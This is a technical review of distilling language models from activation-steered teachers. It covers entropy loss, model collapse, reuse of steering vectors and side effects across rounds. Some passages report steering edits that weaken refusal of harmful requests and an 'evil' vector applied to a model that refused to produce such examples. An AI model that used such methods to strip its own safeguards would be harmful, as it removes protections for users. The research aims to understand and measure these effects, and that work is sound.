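The loss function matters too. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, measured variety by entropy, −Σ p(a) log p(a), which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. They proved that a student trained to convergence on the KL divergence from teacher to student has, on average over the training contexts,

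H(p) = H(q) + D_KL(q ‖ p)

where H is entropy, q is the teacher and p is the student. Such a student can't be narrower than its teacher on average, and whatever it fails to learn makes it more uncertain. Ordinary fine-tuning on sampled text is a special case. The KL divergence from student to teacher has no such guarantee and usually lowers entropy, because it penalises the student heavily for tokens the teacher considers unlikely and only lightly for ignoring some of the likely ones.

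Zucchet and Linderman found that the direction of the divergence mattered two to three times as much for the loss of variety as on-policy sampling, which is often blamed for it. On-policy sampling slightly raised entropy. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports an example of the loss with the student-to-teacher direction, in which the teacher had an entropy of at least 1 at 18.5% of tokens, compared with 6.8% for its student.

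In self-distillation, a drop in the student's entropy also lowers the entropy of the next teacher. When Zucchet and Linderman used the constantly updated student as the teacher for Olmo 3 7B, entropy collapsed. Using a frozen teacher or a slow-moving average of past students prevented the collapse. Each result comes from a single run, and the teacher saw extra information in its prompt, but the same feedback could arise with steering. Loop E avoids this feedback because its teacher never changes. A version of loop D that re-steered the student after every update would be the most exposed to it.

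Token entropy is an imperfect measure of variety, because a model can vary its wording and still use the same method each time. On the science questions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues' self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models, but their repeated attempts solved fewer new problems.

### What steering adds

The steered teacher's text may already be less varied before any student trains on it. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source. At each of ten strengths, they collected answers to 100 prompts and measured how much the answers compressed as a set, since repeated phrasing compresses well. Variety fell as strength rose for every combination of model and concept except sycophancy in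 the smaller model. Vocabulary within individual answers narrowed much less, so the main change was that answers to different prompts became more alike. This fits a proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues that strong steering pushes a model's predictions towards the same list whatever the prompt.

The correlations show the direction of the change more clearly than its size. Because each prompt has only one answer, they also can't show how much a steered model's answers to the same question would vary.

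Steering towards varied text can make a model's outputs more varied. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) steered four models towards one of 11 languages, or towards human-written text and away from machine back-translations. When the prompt contained no examples, most settings made the generated texts more diverse, especially steering at early layers of the smaller models. With examples in the prompt, the gains were smaller and some settings reduced diversity. When steered strongly, the Llama models often repeated themselves or wrote nothing.

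How often steered text degenerates depends heavily on the vector. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), steering lowered an automated fluency score only from 4.16 to 3.98 out of 5. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports far greater damage from steering against fabrication. As the strength went from −0.5 to −1.5, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5 to 14 with a vector computed at the end of the prompt, and from 8 to 276 with one computed from response tokens. Random vectors left perplexity almost unchanged. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), repetition in Gemma 2 2B also increased with the share of token positions steered.

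No published study seems to have measured whether students of steered teachers write less varied text than students of unsteered ones. Deshpande and colleagues used their steered text to train classifiers, which don't generate text. Only 29 of their 112 steered datasets produced better classifiers than prompted text did, and for sycophancy and unfaithfulness, datasets that expressed the concept more strongly tended to produce worse classifiers. Narrow data evidently hurts a classifier's performance, but a classifier can't reproduce that narrowness in its output as a language model would.

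Zucchet and Linderman's equation suggests that a student fine-tuned on the steered text until convergence has the teacher's entropy plus its own remaining error, so if that error is small, the student's output is nearly as narrow as the teacher's. The repetition in Roe and colleagues' chains suggests that the student would also learn any degenerate text left in the data. In loop D, each new application of the vector could then further narrow the output of a student that is already less varied than the original model. Loop C gives some protection if training is brief, because each student starts with the original model's full range and only partly learns the narrower one.

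### Keeping earlier data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the outcome changes if developers add each round's outputs to all the earlier data instead of replacing it. For finite samples, the earlier formula shows why. In round t, the newest batch makes up only 1/t of the pool, and its sampling error contributes in proportion to the square of that share. Expected variety therefore shrinks by a factor of

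1 − 1/(nt²)

instead of 1 − 1/n. With 100 samples per round, replacement leaves 37% of the variety after 100 rounds, while accumulation leaves more than 98% however long the chain runs.

Researchers still disagree about how well this works. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that an accumulated pool eventually becomes mostly synthetic and can produce a worse model than real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study where error levelled off and another where collapse persisted despite mixing. Some of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. One group called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not.

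Keeping a fixed share of original data also limits sharpening. In the 60/40 example at temperature 0.8, the split settles at 63/37 if half of every round's data comes from the original distribution, and at 92/8 if only a tenth does, instead of heading towards 100/0. This may not fix every fault, however. When Han filled half of each training set with one-token-at-a-time answers from the original LLaDA, the model retained much more of the dependence between words, but the first end marker still moved forward to position 61.

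For baking, it is less obvious which data to keep. Ordinary text from the original model preserves variety but dilutes the trait. Text from the first steered teacher preserves the trait and whatever variety that teacher had, so it is the better choice in loops A and B. In loop D it would limit the trait, because re-steering is meant to push the trait beyond the first teacher's level.

### Temperature, sample size and penalties

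Sampling at temperature 1 completely removes the sharpening in the calculation, but it produces more bad text. Zucchet and Linderman's result implies that models trained on text tend to give too much probability to tokens that the data would not contain, and a lower temperature hides this. At temperature 1, a developer may therefore need a stricter filter, which brings back selection. Temperature 1 also doesn't guarantee that the outputs stay varied. In Han's chains, the decoding rule narrowed the answers even at that temperature. Discarding unlikely tokens before sampling, a common option in ordinary language models, would also narrow the outputs.

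Larger samples are an easy way to reduce sampling error, but they help only with that. Doubling n halves the expected loss of variety from sampling error in each round. Sampling several responses to each prompt is particularly useful for preserving different answers to the same question, since the student can't learn from a single response that other answers were possible.

The last remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. If training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from student to original, the best possible student is

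p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where p₀ is the original model. Take two kinds of answer that start at 50/50, with a reward difference that would multiply the odds by 1.5 at β = 1. The student settles at 60/40, however many rounds follow. If the developer instead measures the penalty from the latest student each time, every round multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, and ten rounds give 98/2. The penalty therefore needs a fixed reference.

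Even then, the penalty may fail when the teacher is derived from the student. Nicolicioiu and colleagues built a small example with two equally rewarded groups of actions. GRPO kept both groups with any positive penalty, whereas self-distillation settled on one of them at every penalty strength they tried. In their theory, the penalty weakens the teacher's preference for typical answers but doesn't remove it. A penalty towards the original model also works against baking, because the trait is supposed to make the student differ from that model. Measuring the penalty from the first steered teacher would avoid that conflict, but it would also preserve any loss of variety that steering had already caused.

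## Does the same steering vector keep working from round to round?

Loops C and D apply a steering vector before every round, but from the second round on, earlier distillation has already changed the model being steered. A developer can reuse the vector computed on the original model, which relies on that direction still having the same effect, or extract a new one from the latest student. Extracting a new vector requires the student to still behave differently with and without the trait, and baking tends to shrink that difference.

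### Why a new vector can be weaker

Suppose the vector is the average activation with a request for brevity minus the average without one. Measured along the trait, the original model sits at 0 without the request and at 1 with it, so the difference is 1. A baked student already sits at x without the request. If the request still adds 1, the new difference is

(x + 1) − x = 1

and the new vector is as long as the old one, because a constant shift cancels in the subtraction. But an answer can only get so short. If the request can't move the student beyond 1, the difference is 1 − x. A student at 0.4 then yields a vector 60% as long as the original, and a student at 0.9 yields one 10% as long. The choice of contrast matters too. Comparing requests for short answers with requests for long ones should work for as long as the student still writes at length when asked.

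Extraction can also fail completely. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) kept only answers that a judge model scored as coherent and as matching the intended half of the contrast. A student with the trait thoroughly baked in might produce almost no usable answers for the half without it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports the reverse problem with gpt-oss-20b, which refused to write "evil" examples and so left the half with the trait empty.

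Even a sound vector may add little if the model already shows the trait. Zeng and colleagues steered two models towards 53 traits and scored each trait from 0 to 100. Both models already showed all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness. Steering raised these by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 21.4 and 11.3 points for general traits such as sarcasm. The scale's upper limit explains part of this gap, since a trait that starts above 70 can't gain more than 30 points. The study also compared different traits, not the same trait before and after baking.

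### The part of the vector that misses the trait

Reusing the old vector avoids these problems but repeats its errors. Let v be a steering vector of length one whose cosine with the intended trait direction e is 0.8. It then splits into

v = 0.8e + 0.6u

where u is a direction of length one at right angles to e. The 0.6 follows from Pythagoras, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Each unit of steering that the student absorbs moves it 0.8 towards the trait and 0.6 in a direction nobody asked for. After five units, the student has moved 4 towards the trait and 3 off target. At 0.4 units per round, loop D would get there in 12 or 13 rounds.

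The ratio between the two parts never changes, so a fixed vector doesn't become less accurate. But the off-target part grows, and a side effect too small to notice after one round may be obvious after ten. Measuring displacement along v would not reveal it, because the result would be exactly 5. Loop C limits the problem. With a transfer of 0.4 per round, the displacement settles at 0.67 units, of which 0.4 units are off target.

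Training is unlikely to discard the unwanted part by itself, since Blank and colleagues found that students learn even random vectors. A developer who can identify part of u, such as a change in tone, can subtract it from v before steering, but this works only for side effects that someone has thought to measure.

Extracting a new vector each round might help if each vector's error pointed in a different random direction. The errors would then partly cancel, leaving about 0.6 × √5, or 1.3, off target after five units instead of 3. But the same prompts and the same judge would probably produce much the same error each time. The problem gets worse if baking weakens the trait part of the contrast. If it halves that part to 0.4 and leaves the accidental part at 0.6, the new vector's cosine with the trait falls from 0.8 to 0.55. Scaling the vector back up to its old length would restore the size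 of the push, but most of that push would be off target.

### Vectors carried between related models

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether steering vectors still work after far more training than any baking loop involves. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from OLMo-3-7B pretraining checkpoints, then used them to steer the finished chat model. The earliest usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, but they steered the chat model towards the intended trait.

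Vectors from later checkpoints worked better, and the steering effect dropped after preference training. In a second model, Apertus-8B, most vectors also kept working, but "evil" vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version. So a vector can keep working through a lot of training, though not equally well for every trait.

An old vector that still works may be less effective than a new one. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning by moving them between base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of the same model. In five pairings that involved a base model, the transferred vectors gave 28% to 74% of the improvement from vectors trained on the receiving model. These versions differ by much more than one round of baking, so reusing a vector between rounds may lose less of the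 effect.

When extraction fails, a vector from another version of the model can still be the better choice. Zeng and colleagues could not extract an "evil" vector from the unmodified gpt-oss-20b. Applying one from a fine-tuned variant brought out the trait, although some refusals remained in the model's reasoning.

One possible reason old vectors still work is that fine-tuning barely rotates a model's activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports a cosine above 0.96 between activations before and after training. However, a cosine of 0.96 still allows a shift at right angles to the original activation and 29% as long, and Lu and colleagues steered two of their models with shifts of about that size. When the same 2026 study compared sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations, the similarity fell as low as 0.557.

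### One vector throughout training

Vector-Steered Policy Optimization (VSPO) is closer to loop D than repeated prompt baking is, in that it repeatedly applies a vector rather than a prompt. In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed one vector per behaviour and kept it throughout training. For each question, the current model writes answers at several steering strengths, for example from −0.3 to 0.3. Each answer's reward is a score for correctness plus a bonus proportional to its steering strength. A reinforcement learning update then makes the unsteered model more likely to produce the better-rewarded answers, and the updated model writes the next answers with the same vector.

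One of the behaviours was writing for experts. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, training raised the expertise score of Qwen3-4B's unsteered answers from 26.3 to 64.3 and their accuracy from 44.0% to 75.4%. Rewarding expert style without steering raised the expertise score only to 30.6. Zhang and colleagues also applied the original vector to checkpoints from different stages of training, and the steered answers became steadily more expert as training progressed.

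This is encouraging for reuse, but the rising scores reflect both what training had already put into the weights and whatever the vector still added, so they don't show that each application added as much as the one before. Training also used rewards to select among the answers and a penalty to keep the model near a reference model. Plain distillation has neither, so loop D would do less to correct an off-target shift that made answers wrong.

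Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, report a case in which adding the vector again after training did harm. Their vector points from the model's own answers towards the reference answers in a training set. They computed it once, so that it would stay fixed, and added it to the student during training. After they removed it, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 62.9% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the vector back at test time removed the gain. This result may not carry over to loop D, where only the teacher runs with the vector, but it shows that steering a trained model again need not add to what it gained from training.

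### New steering every round

*Self-Improving Model Steering* instead derives new steering functions in every round, using rankings of the steered model's own answers. It computes them from the differences between the unsteered model's activations on the better answers and on the worse ones.

The researchers measured how often Llama-3-8B's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. The rate was 2.9% without steering, then 11.9%, 13.2% and 20.1% after one, two and three rounds. It stayed at about 20% in the fourth and fifth rounds. Steering learned once from an existing dataset of ranked answers reached 18.4%, slightly less than three or more rounds using self-generated contrasts.

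The gain was much smaller when the model could write longer answers. Steering raised the score by 17 points when answers were limited to 128 tokens, but with a limit of 2,048 it raised the score from 20.6% to 26.4%, a gain of about 6 points. Steering learned from answers that the researchers had randomly labelled good or bad also raised the 128-token score, to 6.0%, so not all of the improvement came from the ranking.

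Since the weights never change, the plateau can't come from a trait baked into them. It might reflect a related problem, in which better and worse answers become more alike as the steered model improves, leaving less to learn from. One variant keeps answers from earlier rounds and learns from the pairs that differ most. It peaked at 20.5% in the fourth round, barely higher than the standard method.

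Two parts of the method could carry over to baking. A developer could keep old answers without the trait, so that there is always something to contrast with the answers that show it. The developer could also run every round's answers through the original model, which would make the vectors comparable across rounds. A vector measured that way would still have to work when added to the student's activations, and this method never adds it there.

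### Behaviour can return while the edit stays

Later training can remove a steered behaviour even when the weight change that produced it remains. Glass and colleagues amplified a brevity direction in the weight matrices of five models, then trained all the weights further. They used two methods, supervised fine-tuning on 262,144 general examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on human preferences scores the answers. The table gives the average answer length in tokens when the prompt asked for a brief summary.

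| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82 | 53 | 53 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 170 | 85 | 70 | 77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 130 | 76 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31 | 17 | 27 | 15 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 127 | 72 | 128 | 75 |

They measured how much of the effect survived with

(L_original − L_trained) / (L_original − L_edited)

where L is the average length. The mean was 73% after supervised training and 103% after RLHF. The first figure hides a split, since the three Llama models kept all of their brevity, Qwen lost most of it and SOLAR lost all of it. RLHF by itself shortened the unedited models' answers only from 108 to 96 tokens on average, so the edit accounts for most of the brevity there. Glass and colleagues report no such control for supervised training, which might have shortened the Llama answers without any edit.

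The other edit weakened refusal of harmful requests. Supervised training removed 69% of its effect on average, and RLHF removed 2%. About 0.1% of the supervised examples were refusals, which directly opposed the edit, whereas few examples in either dataset opposed brevity. The two kinds of training used different data, so the gap between 69% and 2% can't be attributed to the methods alone.

In the weights, however, training barely reversed the edits. For each edited matrix W and steering direction d, the product dᵀW determines which inputs make the layer write along d, and how strongly. Across all the runs, training undid an average of only 0.4% of the edit's change to this product's size. In SOLAR, brevity disappeared completely even though training undid at most 0.1% of the edit. Training did change the matrices along d, by nearly three times as much as along a random direction, but it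 mostly added new patterns instead of restoring the old one.

A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose later layers use the sum a + b to determine when an answer ends, and a higher sum makes answers shorter. Here a is the activation along d, and b is the activation along another direction. The edit raises a from 1 to 2. If training favours longer answers, it can lower b from 0 to −1. The sum is then back at 1 and the answers are long again, even though the edit is untouched and a is still 2.

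Glass and colleagues suggest that steering along the old direction would no longer work after such a recovery, but they didn't test this, and the recovery alone doesn't imply it. In the example, adding to a would still raise the sum unless training had also made the later layers insensitive to a. For developers who can steer at run time, Glass and colleagues recommend recomputing the vector after fine-tuning.

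In most baking rounds the training text shows the trait, so training does little to suppress it. Training could suppress the trait more when a developer mixes in ordinary conversations to protect other abilities. The developer can then easily test which vector to use by steering the latest student with the old vector and with a new one of equal length, and comparing both with the unsteered student.

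### Side effects that general tests miss

Some of the best evidence on side effects comes from preventative steering, which adds the vector to the student during training and removes it afterwards. This is meant to stop the student from learning an unwanted trait from its data, because the weights don't have to change to produce a trait that the vector already supplies.

Training a student to match unsteered text while it runs with αv is the reverse of baking. The student has to learn to cancel the vector, so its own activations move towards h − αv. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmless medical answers, including some that the model had written itself, while steering it towards sycophancy or hallucination. As expected, when they removed the vector, the trained model scored close to zero on the trait, below its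 normal level.

They also taught the model 1,000 recent facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on them from 6% to 93% but made it hallucinate more. Bringing hallucination back to its original level lowered accuracy to 79% with preventative steering and to 37% with run-time steering of the trained model. MMLU scores stayed the same under preventative steering, so a general test can fail to detect the loss of newly learned facts.

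It can also miss a change in an unrelated behaviour. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on text full of hallucinations while adding a hallucination vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest steering left the hallucination score at 77%. Over the same range of strengths, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 72% to 4%. Most of the change in refusal came at strengths that left the hallucination score above 96%, while coherence and MMLU hardly changed.

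The side effect was welcome here, and some of it may have only restored refusal that the hallucination data seems to have weakened. A sycophancy vector produced smaller changes, with safety scores rising on some benchmarks and falling on others. Each result comes from a single run. Still, an off-target effect larger than the intended one is a serious concern for a loop that applies the same vector ten times.

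### Answers that break off and start again

Models can also visibly resist steering within a response. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards unrelated concepts. When asked about probability and steered towards body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began writing about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to probability. It restarted and improved in 3.8% of steered answers. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%, and no model restarted in 7,892 unsteered answers.

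The model seems to restart mainly in reaction to the text already in its context. When the researchers gave the unsteered Llama model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Under steering, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about 50% of those restarts improved the answer. Restarts were most common at moderate steering strengths, because stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover.

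A vector for brevity or cheerfulness doesn't change the subject of an answer, so it should trigger fewer restarts than these unrelated concepts did. But if any restarts remain in the training data, the student would learn to produce them. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction and found that it restarted more often under steering, but that its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer. In loop D, the student would write the next round's data, so a developer should remove answers containing restarts before each round of training.
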